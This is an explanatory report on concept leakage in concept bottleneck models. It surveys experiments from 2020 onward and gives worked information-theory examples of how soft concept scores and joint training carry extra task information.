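# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models, and whether a named variable can stand for its concept in a proof

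## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is its concept layer supposed to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first scores an input, such as a photograph, on a list of concepts that people named in advance ("black wings", "hooked beak"). It then computes its answer from those scores and nothing else. In an ordinary image classifier, the numbers in the layers between the pixels and the answer have no names. In a CBM, a person can look at the scores, see roughly why the model gave its answer, and correct any wrong scores.

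Two 2021 papers, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues), reported that the scores can contain more information than the concepts they are named after. This is called leakage, and it is a problem both for readable explanations and for anyone who wants to use such a score in a formal proof. For example, a proof that a vehicle stops for every obstacle needs a symbol for "obstacle", and a learned score of that name is the obvious candidate.

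### The two parts of the model

The current design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which writes the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept scores $\hat{c} = (\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_k)$, one for each concept. The label predictor $f$ maps these scores to a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the task label $y$. Each training example needs the input, the task label, and a label $c_j$ from a human annotator for every concept. After training, the model needs only the input.

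Koh and colleagues used two test cases, knee X-rays and bird photographs. For the X-rays, the task label is the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, and the concepts are ten findings that radiologists grade when they assess severity, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The 11,788 bird photographs have 200 species as task labels and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as concepts. The crowdworkers who labelled the attributes often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label, including those that don't show the wings.

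Systems for face recognition and animal identification already used the two-step idea in 2009, but end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn almost any modern network into a CBM by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. They also systematically studied what happens when someone edits the scores.

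### Three ways to train it

Training uses a task loss $L_Y$, which measures how far the predicted task label is from the true one, and a concept loss $L_{C_j}$, which does the same for concept $j$. The schemes differ in how they combine the two losses and in what input $f$ receives during training. In the table, the sums run over training examples $i$ and concepts $j$.

| Scheme | What training minimises | What $f$ receives in training |
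|---|---|---|
| Independent | $\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)})$ for $g$; separately, $\sum_i L_Y(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)})$ for $f$ | the annotators' concept labels |
| Sequential | the same loss for $g$; then, with $g$ fixed, $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)})$ for $f$ | the scores of the finished $g$ |
| Joint | $\sum_i \big[ L_Y(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}) \big]$ for both at once | the scores of a $g$ that is still changing |

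Under every scheme, $f$ takes the output of $g$ as input at test time, which is when an independently trained $f$ first receives predicted scores. Joint training also updates $g$ using the task loss, so it can change the scores to suit the task. The weight $\lambda$ controls the extent of this change. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as $\lambda$ approaches infinity, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

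The choice of training method mattered little on the knee data. The typical error (root mean square) on the severity scale, which runs from 0 to 3, was 0.435 for the independent model, 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The choice mattered more on the bird data, where the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, against about 24% for the independent and sequential models and 17.5% for the ordinary network. But the joint model's average concept error was hardly different, at 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two bottleneck models.

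### Logits, soft scores and hard scores

For a yes-or-no concept, the raw output of $g$ is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ maps a logit to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. Logits and probabilities are both soft scores. A hard score is one that the model sets to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) use a threshold to produce hard scores for concepts that can occur together. For concepts that exclude one another, such as wing colours, they set the most probable one to 1 and the rest to 0.

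*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a variant without a threshold. Its $f$ receives only zeros and ones, but the model averages $f$'s predictions over the possible combinations, weighting each prediction by the probability $g$ gives that combination, so the final output still depends on those probabilities.

Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass logits to $f$. When they passed probabilities in the joint model instead, species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the logits into probabilities makes optimisation harder.

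### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept score with another value, and the model recomputes its output. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with an animal classifier that wrongly gives "two-legged" a score of 0.9 and answers "T-Rex". When a person sets the score to 0, the answer changes to "cat".

Being able to change the model's answer by editing its concepts was the main selling point of the 2020 design. A network that predicts concepts on a separate branch from its answer can predict them very accurately, but editing them doesn't change the answer. In a CBM, $f$ computes the answer from the edited concepts. A radiologist can correct the model when it mistakes an image artefact for a bone spur, or test whether it would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were normal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga,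 2026) adds another use, in which an expert supplies a finding as a hint before the model has processed the image.

On the knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with the annotators' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist using the model. With all ten scores replaced, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its $f$ was trained on the annotators' values.

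Two details in the same experiments suggest a problem. Bird models that pass logits to $f$ cannot take a plain "yes", because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and to the 5th for "no", a choice they call ad hoc. In a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted scores with the true values made the final predictions slightly worse, so the scores in that model served some purpose other than reporting the findings.

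An intervention also shows only how the model's prediction changes with a concept score, which may differ from how the disease would change with the concept itself. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the "swelling" score can improve the prediction, but draining the swelling would not change the arthritis.

### Entropy, mutual information and a complete concept set

Stating what the concept layer should guarantee requires a way to measure information. The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$ in bits. Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* explains it as the number of yes/no questions needed to guess $Y$ with the best questioning strategy. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $C$ is known. The mutual information $I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$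 reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

Take four equally common birds: crow, blackbird, robin and heron. Guessing the species takes two yes/no questions, so $H(Y) = 2$ bits. Let the only concept be "black wings", true of the crow and the blackbird. Its label leaves two candidates, so $H(Y \mid C) = 1$ and $I(Y;C) = 1$ bit. Now suppose that the photograph $X$ always settles the species. Then the photograph still has something to add once the label is known:

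$$I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If we add a second concept, "bigger than a pigeon", which is true of the crow and the heron, the two labels together identify the bird, and $I(Y;X \mid C)$ drops to zero. A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero, meaning the true concept values contain all the information the input has about the task label.

The word "completeness" comes from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), where it describes how well a set of concepts accounts for a given network's predictions. Havasi and colleagues tied it to the equation above and proposed the score $I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X)$, which equals 1 for a complete set and one half for "black wings" alone.

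Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that CBMs tacitly assume completeness. Real concept sets are mostly incomplete, because annotation is expensive and, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, it is hard to know beforehand which concepts a future task will need. The bird dataset is a partial, slightly artificial exception. Majority voting gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so the set is complete by construction if no two species share all 112 values.

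Leakage is information in the concept scores that the concept labels do not contain. Suppose the "black wings" score is 0.95 for crows, 0.85 for blackbirds, 0.15 for robins and 0.05 for herons. Thresholding the score at 0.5 labels every bird correctly, so concept accuracy is 100%. But $f$ can also determine the species from the soft score. The leakage is $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = 1$ bit, which is unrelated to whether the wings are black. Hard scores remove this bit, so the best possible $f$ names the right species half the time.

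Since $g$ computes its scores from the input alone, $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;X \mid C)$. If the concept set is complete, the scores therefore cannot leak additional information about the task label. A score can still carry other information, such as the background of the photo or the value of a neighbouring concept.

### The promise, and the weaker fact

The concept layer is supposed to guarantee that the output depends on the input only through the values of the named concepts. If $g$ makes no mistakes, two photographs with the same concept values must then get the same output. If $g$ does make mistakes, the output may be wrong, but only because some concept has the wrong value, which a person can find and correct.

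The architecture alone ensures only that the output depends on the input through $k$ numbers. Koh and colleagues write that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", which is true of every model of the form $f(g(x))$, however it was trained. The leaky bird classifier meets this condition but still breaks the promise, because it gives different answers for a crow and a blackbird that have the same concept value.

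The bird model's 112 concept scores have more than enough capacity to identify the species. Telling 200 species apart takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, which a single soft score with 200 distinguishable levels can carry. Hard scores hold one bit each, so 112 of them are also enough, but a hard score can carry other information only by sometimes being wrong about its own concept. Havasi and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage, while Makonnen and colleagues cite the 2021 experiments as evidence that hard models also leak, but less than soft ones.

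*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the training objective leaves a gap. The concept loss rewards a score for making the concept recoverable but does not penalise any other information in the score. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. In this report's notation, the missing condition is $I(\hat{C}_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$, which means that the score contains no further information about the input once the concept label is known.

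Requiring I(·) to be zero is demanding and excludes some harmless behaviour. A model that gives "black wings" 0.99 on a sharp photo and 0.7 on a blurred one violates the condition, because the score then holds information about the blur. The definition therefore counts even justified uncertainty as leakage. For a deterministic $g$, the condition allows only one score value for "yes" and one for "no", which amounts to a hard score that is never wrong.

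A CBM can make accurate predictions from the $k$ numbers in its concept layer without relying on what the concepts mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by training several CBMs on shuffled concept labels, so that the names no longer match what the images show. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. A hard CBM stayed at or near chance, but a model called LF-CBM remained almost as accurate as with the true labels.

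Researchers have proposed many more designs since 2020. Some replace each score with a vector (concept embedding models), some model the dependencies between concepts, and some replace human labels with concepts taken from a pretrained vision-language model or discovered in a network's activations. What the concept layer is supposed to guarantee has changed little, and so has the usual way of checking it. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) observe in *CBM-Bench* that most evaluations still rely on task accuracy and concept accuracy. The leaky classifier of four birds would score 100% on both.

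## What did the first experiments find in the concept scores?

Two short workshop papers in 2021 gave the first evidence of leakage but disagreed about its cause. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, attributed leakage to joint training, in which the task loss also shapes the concept encoder. Soon afterwards, Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in encoders trained without task labels.

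### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues reused the knee X-rays and bird photographs from the original CBM study. On the X-rays, they trained models with one concept score instead of ten and compared each model with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the annotator's value for that one concept. The oracle makes large errors because a single concept is a weak predictor of overall severity. If a model's score contained only its concept, the model's errors should be about as large.

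The joint models predicted severity far better than the oracle. Their typical error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reaches with all ten concepts. The single score named after that finding therefore held nearly everything the full model could use to predict severity.

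Margeloiu and colleagues reported that the independent and sequential models performed about as well as the oracle, which they attributed to training that doesn't reward the encoder for learning the task. They concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves what CBMs promise. But the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, while the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01. This advantage is small compared with that of the joint models, but it suggests there may be a second route for the extra information.

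Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether the label predictor for the birds weighs the concepts as it should. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to estimate how much each concept mattered for each species. They then compared the results with the oracle's using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. The sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24, so the joint model's weights are a poor guide to which features identify a species. They acknowledge that the joint results depend heavily on $\lambda$, the weight of the concept loss. They kept the original settings, 1 for the X-rays and only 0.01 for the birds.

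### Where in the photograph a score comes from

The same paper is better known for its saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", three saliency methods all failed to highlight the leg, even in photographs where the model predicted the concept correctly.

The saliency maps looked much the same for joint and independent models. An independently trained encoder is never trained on the task loss, so joint training cannot explain the maps. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

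The labels are another possible cause. With majority-voted labels, an encoder can score the wings correctly by recognising a crow from any part of its body. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using synthetic images of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When they drew the cards at random, 70% to 80% of the positive influence on most scores came from the right card. When each type of poker hand always contained the same three cards, most maps no longer singled out the right one, although the models got 99.99% of the concept labels right. The two, three and four of hearts now always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the training data which card each name meant.

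In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models without using saliency maps. They altered or masked parts of the input outside a concept's region and measured how much the concept's score changed. Many of the models failed this test too. Raman and colleagues treat this problem as separate from leakage, and I think we should make the same distinction when interpreting the 2021 maps.

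A "wing pattern" score computed from the wing alone may still leak the exact shade of the feathers, and a score that depends on the whole bird may contain no information beyond the label.

### Odd or even, from "is 4" and "is 5"

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the joint-training explanation using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and defined two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Every concept label is therefore 0, so a predictor that sees only the concept labels can do no better than guess whether a digit is odd or even.

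In one experiment, the encoder was trained on the concept labels and frozen, and a label predictor was then trained on its two probabilities. The predictor correctly classified 69% of the test images as odd or even. Because the concept labels never vary, they allow only 50% accuracy, and everything the predictor learned from the scores was leakage. The encoder had never received an odd-or-even label, so joint training cannot be the sole cause of leakage. Reaching 69% accuracy on a balanced yes/no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

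Mahinpei and colleagues' explanation is that a soft score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and so preserves part of the layout of the data. Despite the experimental results, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes sequential training as a "zero-leakage protocol".

The set-up is admittedly odd, because an encoder that never sees a 4 has no reason to learn what one looks like, so "is 4" is a concept in name only. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) instead trained the encoder on 4s and 5s alone, then used it to score the other eight digits. A linear predictor got about 64% of those right. The paper attributes the leakage to domain shift, meaning that the model is given inputs unlike its training data. That explanation fits this version, but Mahinpei and colleagues trained and tested their encoder on the same eight digits,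 so domain shift cannot be the only cause either.

A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used points on a plane, divided among three mutually exclusive concepts. Unlike the missing digits, all three concepts occur in training, and the task boundary cuts across them. The true concept labels predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that takes the coordinates directly as input, even though the sequential model's encoder predicted the correct concept only 87.0% of the time. Adding a sigmoid to the encoder's output lowered the model's task accuracy to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts.

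### Three independent concepts, one of them missing

An incomplete concept set is an obvious reason for a jointly trained model to leak. To study this, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and computed seven input features from them. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the task is to predict whether at least two are positive.

One joint model with scores for only $x$ and $y$ reached an AUC of 0.999 on the task, while a network that received the two true labels reached 0.875. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

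That 0.875 is the best any predictor can do with the two labels. Half the time the labels agree and determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on $z$, which is a coin flip. By the same reasoning, the highest possible accuracy from the labels is 75%, which the network with true labels achieved. Mahinpei and colleagues give the maximum as about 83%, which is too high. The joint model exceeded 90%, so its two scores must have contained information about $z$.

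To detect leakage, the first experiments used a purity test, which measures how well each score alone predicts each true concept. The concepts are independent, so a pure score should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. The table gives the results for the $x$ and $y$ scores in three joint models.

| Joint model | Own concept | The other of $x$ and $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
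| Scores for $x$, $y$ and $z$ | above 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Scores for $x$ and $y$ | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Scores for $x$ and $y$, plus a free one | above 0.999 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

Leaving out $z$ made the leakage worse, but the scores were impure even with all three concepts present, so a missing concept is not the only cause. With the complete set, the labels already determine the task, so the leaked information is about the other concepts.

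The free score in the last model had no concept label. It was meant to capture the missing concept and keep it out of the other two scores. Mahinpei and colleagues judge that this failed, because the free score predicted $z$ with an AUC of $0.4 \pm 0.4$ across runs.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, and training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled score. If the $\pm 0.4$ is a standard deviation, the AUC was typically about 0.4 away from 0.5, so the free score may well have encoded $z$ in most runs, sometimes with the sign reversed. The table still supports the narrower claim that the named scores remained impure.

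### Whitened concepts and random ones

Concept whitening (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) removes correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that chosen dimensions line up with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", but none with "is 3".

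In a run selected for passing all three of the method's own purity checks, a small network trained on one dimension at a time could predict any of the three concepts from any dimension with over 95% accuracy. Removing correlation leaves other kinds of statistical dependence in place. Each dimension is also a whole map of activations, while the standard check uses only a single number that summarises it. Correlation between scores is therefore not the only cause of leakage.

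The 95% should be compared with about 83%, the score from always answering "no", because each concept is true of about one digit in six. The classifier's last layer also uses only the average of each map, so other information in the map may never reach the answer. The weights were still misleading. They were 0.874 for the "is 1" dimension and 0.056 for "is 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

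Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the meaningful concepts with random ones to rule out the possibility that "is 4" leaked information about odd and even because both concern digits. They divided the space of pixel values with random planes and labelled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the encoder was again trained without the task labels.

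| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Leakage therefore doesn't require the concepts to be related in meaning to the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* later used a similar idea in its shuffled-label test, which checks finished models.

Mahinpei and colleagues also read the middle column as a warning that hard concepts carry more information than intended. They do, but a random split of the images is informative about which digit they show, and the labels contain that information too. Only the gap between the columns is leakage, and it grows from 3 points with one concept to 14 with a hundred.

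### Is softness the whole explanation?

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) called leakage "solely a symptom" of soft scores. They compared soft and hard scores on simple clusters of points and on the odd-or-even task, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Their label predictor took a vote among the three training examples with the most similar scores, so the results did not depend on how well a second neural network had trained.

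On clusters whose concept labels carry no information about the task, soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy and hard scores gave 49.5%. When every point had the same concept label, soft scores gave 98.1% and hard scores 47.4%. On the digits, soft scores gave 67.3% and hard scores 50.5%, which reproduces the 2021 result.

These tests were unlikely to detect leakage from hard scores, because hard scores leak only through the encoder's mistakes, and the concepts here were either easy to learn or never true. The experiments show that soft scores are enough for leakage to occur, but they don't test how hard scores behave when an encoder makes many mistakes.

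Lockhart and colleagues also wanted to keep the useful part of a soft score, its uncertainty. They ran the encoder repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, converted each score to 0 or 1, and averaged the predictions. Accuracy on the digits stayed at chance (50.2%). On a dataset where an ambiguous concept is a clue to the task label, accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary hard scores to 95.2%. Averaging the soft scores instead brought the leakage back, and accuracy on the digits was 64.9%.

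### Do separately trained networks hide the same information?

If each training run encodes extra information differently, training several models and keeping only what they have in common could remove it. Cunningham reported in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda* that this worked on strings of random bits. Half of each string had a prescribed encoding, and the networks encoded the other half in small variations around it. An encoder trained to work with several of the networks' decoders at once conveyed the prescribed half and lost most of the rest.

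Cunningham then tried the idea on CBMs in *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a study posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2023. It uses the bird photographs without majority voting, so that a model cannot recognise the species and look up its attributes. Joint models named about 70% of species correctly and sequential models about 40%. When Cunningham replaced all the scores with true concept values, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential ones.

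Surprisingly, one joint model's label predictor performed almost as well with another joint model's concept scores as with its own model's, so the two models had encoded much of the extra information in the same way. The match was weaker when one of the models used dropout, and it mostly disappeared when their values of $\lambda$ were very different. Even a sequential model's label predictor performed better with scores from joint models, which it had never been trained on, than with scores from its own encoder.

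The extra information tended to be in the scores for concepts whose labels have low entropy, such as attributes that are almost never present. Those scores need to carry little information about their own concept, so they can carry other information as well.

These results suggest that leakage is not random residue from a particular run. The shared encoding may come from the network that all the models started from, which was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sharing disappeared when Cunningham trained two models from scratch, but those models were also much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The shared encodings were also not identical, since a small classifier could tell with 82% to 98% accuracy which of two models had produced a set of scores.

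### What the small experiments could not show

Most of these studies detected leakage by training a new predictor to exploit it. This shows that the leaked information is available, but an ordinary CBM with informative concepts may rely on it much less. The results are also in different units (severity error, AUC, percentage accuracy), so they don't show whether the X-ray models leak more than the toy ones.

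The evidence that leakage does harm was even weaker. The 2021 papers argued that leakage makes a CBM uninterpretable, but they had no agreed measure of interpretability to test this against. Espinosa Zarlenga raises the same objection to much of the later literature. The most concrete evidence in the 2021 papers was a few misleading weights, some from a single selected run.

The most quoted result comes from the most extreme case, in which the two digits named by the concepts were absent from the images. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even test with those digits put back. The true concept labels then determine the answer for a fifth of the images, which allows about 60% accuracy overall. Accuracy was 59.6% with hard scores and 64.2% with soft scores, so the advantage of soft scores fell from 17 points to 4.6.

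## How does extra information get into a concept score, and why does the label predictor use it?

The last step of a concept encoder is usually linear. The network turns an input $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and the logit for a concept is $\ell = w \cdot h(x) + b$. Inputs with $\ell = 0$ form the decision surface between "yes" and "no", and $\ell / \lVert w \rVert$ is an input's signed distance from that surface in feature space. The soft score is the sigmoid of the logit, which preserves order, so it reflects how far an input lies from the surface as well as which side it is on. The concept label gives only the side.

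Mahinpei and colleagues checked this explanation on their odd-or-even task, where the encoder scored "is 4" and "is 5" on images of other digits. They found the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. An image's position along this direction separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy, and its correlation was −0.72 with the "is 4" score and −0.67 with the "is 5" score. The two scores were therefore noisy copies of a coordinate that is useful for the task but unrelated to either concept. In their experiment with points on a plane, a plot of the three concept scores showed the original layout of the points almost intact.

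Mahinpei and colleagues write that soft scores "necessarily" encode how the data are distributed, but an ideal encoder would be an exception. Cross-entropy, the usual concept loss, is lowest when the score equals the probability that the label is 1 given the input. If the input determines the label, that probability is exactly 0 or 1, and the score carries no information beyond the label. But a finite logit never gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, and moving closer soon reduces the loss very little. When the label is 1, raising the score from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss on that example by 0.04, and going on to 0.999 lowers it by only another 0.01. Training stops while scores for the same label still differ, and those differences depend on the input.

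Almudévar and colleagues would call such a score sufficient, because it contains all the information about its concept, but not minimal, because it also contains other information.

### A plastic bag and a pedestrian

In an invented example, a driving model has one concept, "obstacle", and predicts whether a human driver would brake. Annotators label both plastic bags and pedestrians as obstacles, but drivers brake only for pedestrians.

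| Scene | Share of scenes | Concept label | Concept score | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1/2 | 0 | 0.02 | no |
| Plastic bag | 1/4 | 1 | 0.70 | no |
| Pedestrian | 1/4 | 1 | 0.98 | yes |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score matches the label in every scene, so concept accuracy is 100%. Drivers brake in a quarter of the scenes, which gives the task label an entropy of

$$H(Y) = -\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 = 0.811 \text{ bits}.$$

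The concept label removes part of this uncertainty. If there is no obstacle, the driver never brakes. If there is one, the driver brakes half the time, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so

$$I(C;Y) = 0.811 - \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1\right) = 0.311 \text{ bits}.$$

The score takes a different value for each kind of scene, so it leaves no uncertainty about the label, and $I(\hat{C};Y) = 0.811$ bits. The half-bit difference between this and $I(C;Y)$ is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as $I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$.

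A label predictor trained on these scores learns to predict braking only when the score is above a cut-off between 0.70 and 0.98, such as 0.85. It then predicts every driver's action correctly, whereas a predictor given the labels instead of the scores can be right in at most 75% of scenes. The predictor trained on scores uses the variable named "obstacle" to detect pedestrians.

The task loss explains why training ends up there. If a predictor reads some variable $Z$, the lowest average cross-entropy it can reach, measured in bits, is $H(Y \mid Z)$. Reading scores instead of labels therefore lowers the best possible loss by

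$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}) = I(\hat{C};Y) - I(C;Y),$$

which is half a bit here. The leaked information is worth exactly its own size in loss. The task loss also contains no term that separates an improvement based on the concept's meaning from one based on leakage. Makonnen and colleagues accordingly class leakage as shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on any regularity that works, including ones their designers did not intend.

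Independent training removes this incentive, because $f$ then trains only on concept labels. It learns that an obstacle means a one-in-two chance of braking, but it cannot learn that scores of 0.70 and 0.98 should give different predictions. The encoder's scores still contain the half bit. When $f$ receives a 0.70 at test time, its output depends on how it interpolates between the two label values used in training.

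### What joint training adds

Under sequential training, the gap between 0.70 and 0.98 is a by-product of how bags and pedestrians look. Joint training can widen such a gap or create one.

Suppose that $f$ computes the probability of braking as $\hat{y} = \sigma(a\ell - b)$ with $a > 0$, and that both losses are cross-entropy. For a single scene, the gradient of the joint loss with respect to the logit $\ell$ is

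$$a(\hat{y} - y) + \lambda(\hat{c} - c),$$

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For an empty road, both terms push the score down. For a pedestrian, both push it up. The bag is the contested case, because its concept label is 1 and its task label is 0. The concept loss pushes its score up, the task loss pushes it down, and the two balance where $a\hat{y} = \lambda(1 - \hat{c})$. A smaller $\lambda$ puts the balance at a lower score. Once it falls below 0.5, the model gets the concept wrong in order to get the task right.

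Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, observed this trade on the bird photographs. They used an encoder whose features each depend on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and measured how often a simple linear predictor could name the species from the resulting concept scores. When the encoder was trained on the concepts alone, the predictor named 43% correctly. Adding the task loss raised this to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so better concept prediction cannot explain the gain.

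### Four causes, tested separately

The bag example combines several conditions that favour leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) varied four of them: weak concept supervision, scores that can express more than the labels, a missing concept, and a label predictor too simple for the task. They set aside encoders too weak to learn the concepts, because a better network usually solves that problem.

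Their five datasets were TabularToy (a table of numbers based on the three-concept data of Mahinpei and colleagues), dSprites and 3dshapes (both computer-drawn shapes), the bird photographs, and HAM10K (skin-lesion images with 18 concepts). They computed two leakage scores for each model, one for extra information about the task and one for extra information about other concepts. They counted one kind of model as leakier than another if at least one score was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower.

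Strengthening concept supervision by raising $\lambda$ reduced the leakage scores to a minimum above zero, where they stayed. This fits the distance explanation, since a very large $\lambda$ approximates sequential training, and sequential models leak too. Raising $\lambda$ beyond about 10 sometimes lowered task accuracy or increased leakage. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of the settings 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in models with probability scores rose well above its minimum.

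### Why logits leak more than probabilities

Models that passed logits to the label predictor $f$ had a higher minimum leakage than models that passed probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less. At low $\lambda$, both kinds leaked heavily.

A logit and its probability contain exactly the same information, because the sigmoid is reversible, but training can use that information more easily when it comes as a logit. Consider two inputs that both have the concept, with logits of 5 and 10. Their probabilities are 0.9933 and 0.99995, and their concept losses differ by less than 0.007, so the concept loss barely favors one over the other. A label predictor given probabilities would need a weight about 750 times as large as one given logits to get the same effect from the difference between the two inputs.

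Concept embedding models pass $f$ even more information, because they give it a whole vector for each concept. They compute two vectors from the input, $v^+$ for "present" and $v^-$ for "absent", and mix them according to the score: $v = \hat{c}\,v^+ + (1-\hat{c})\,v^-$. The concept loss applies only to $\hat{c}$, so the vectors can contain almost anything else about the input. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the task accuracy of these models essentially unchanged. In their own tests, stronger supervision reduced leakage in the scalar scores but increased the information that the vectors held about other concepts.

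Training also simulates interventions on these models by sometimes replacing the predicted score with the true label. This creates another route for leakage. A correct intervention selects $v^+$ when the concept is present and $v^-$ when it is absent, so the task loss favours encoders that put more task information into whichever vector the true label will select. Parisini and colleagues detected this on TabularToy and the bird dataset, but not on the other three datasets.

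### A missing concept

To test incomplete concept sets, Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts and first checked how well a predictor could do the task from the true values of the rest.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Task accuracy from all true labels | From the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
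| Birds | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

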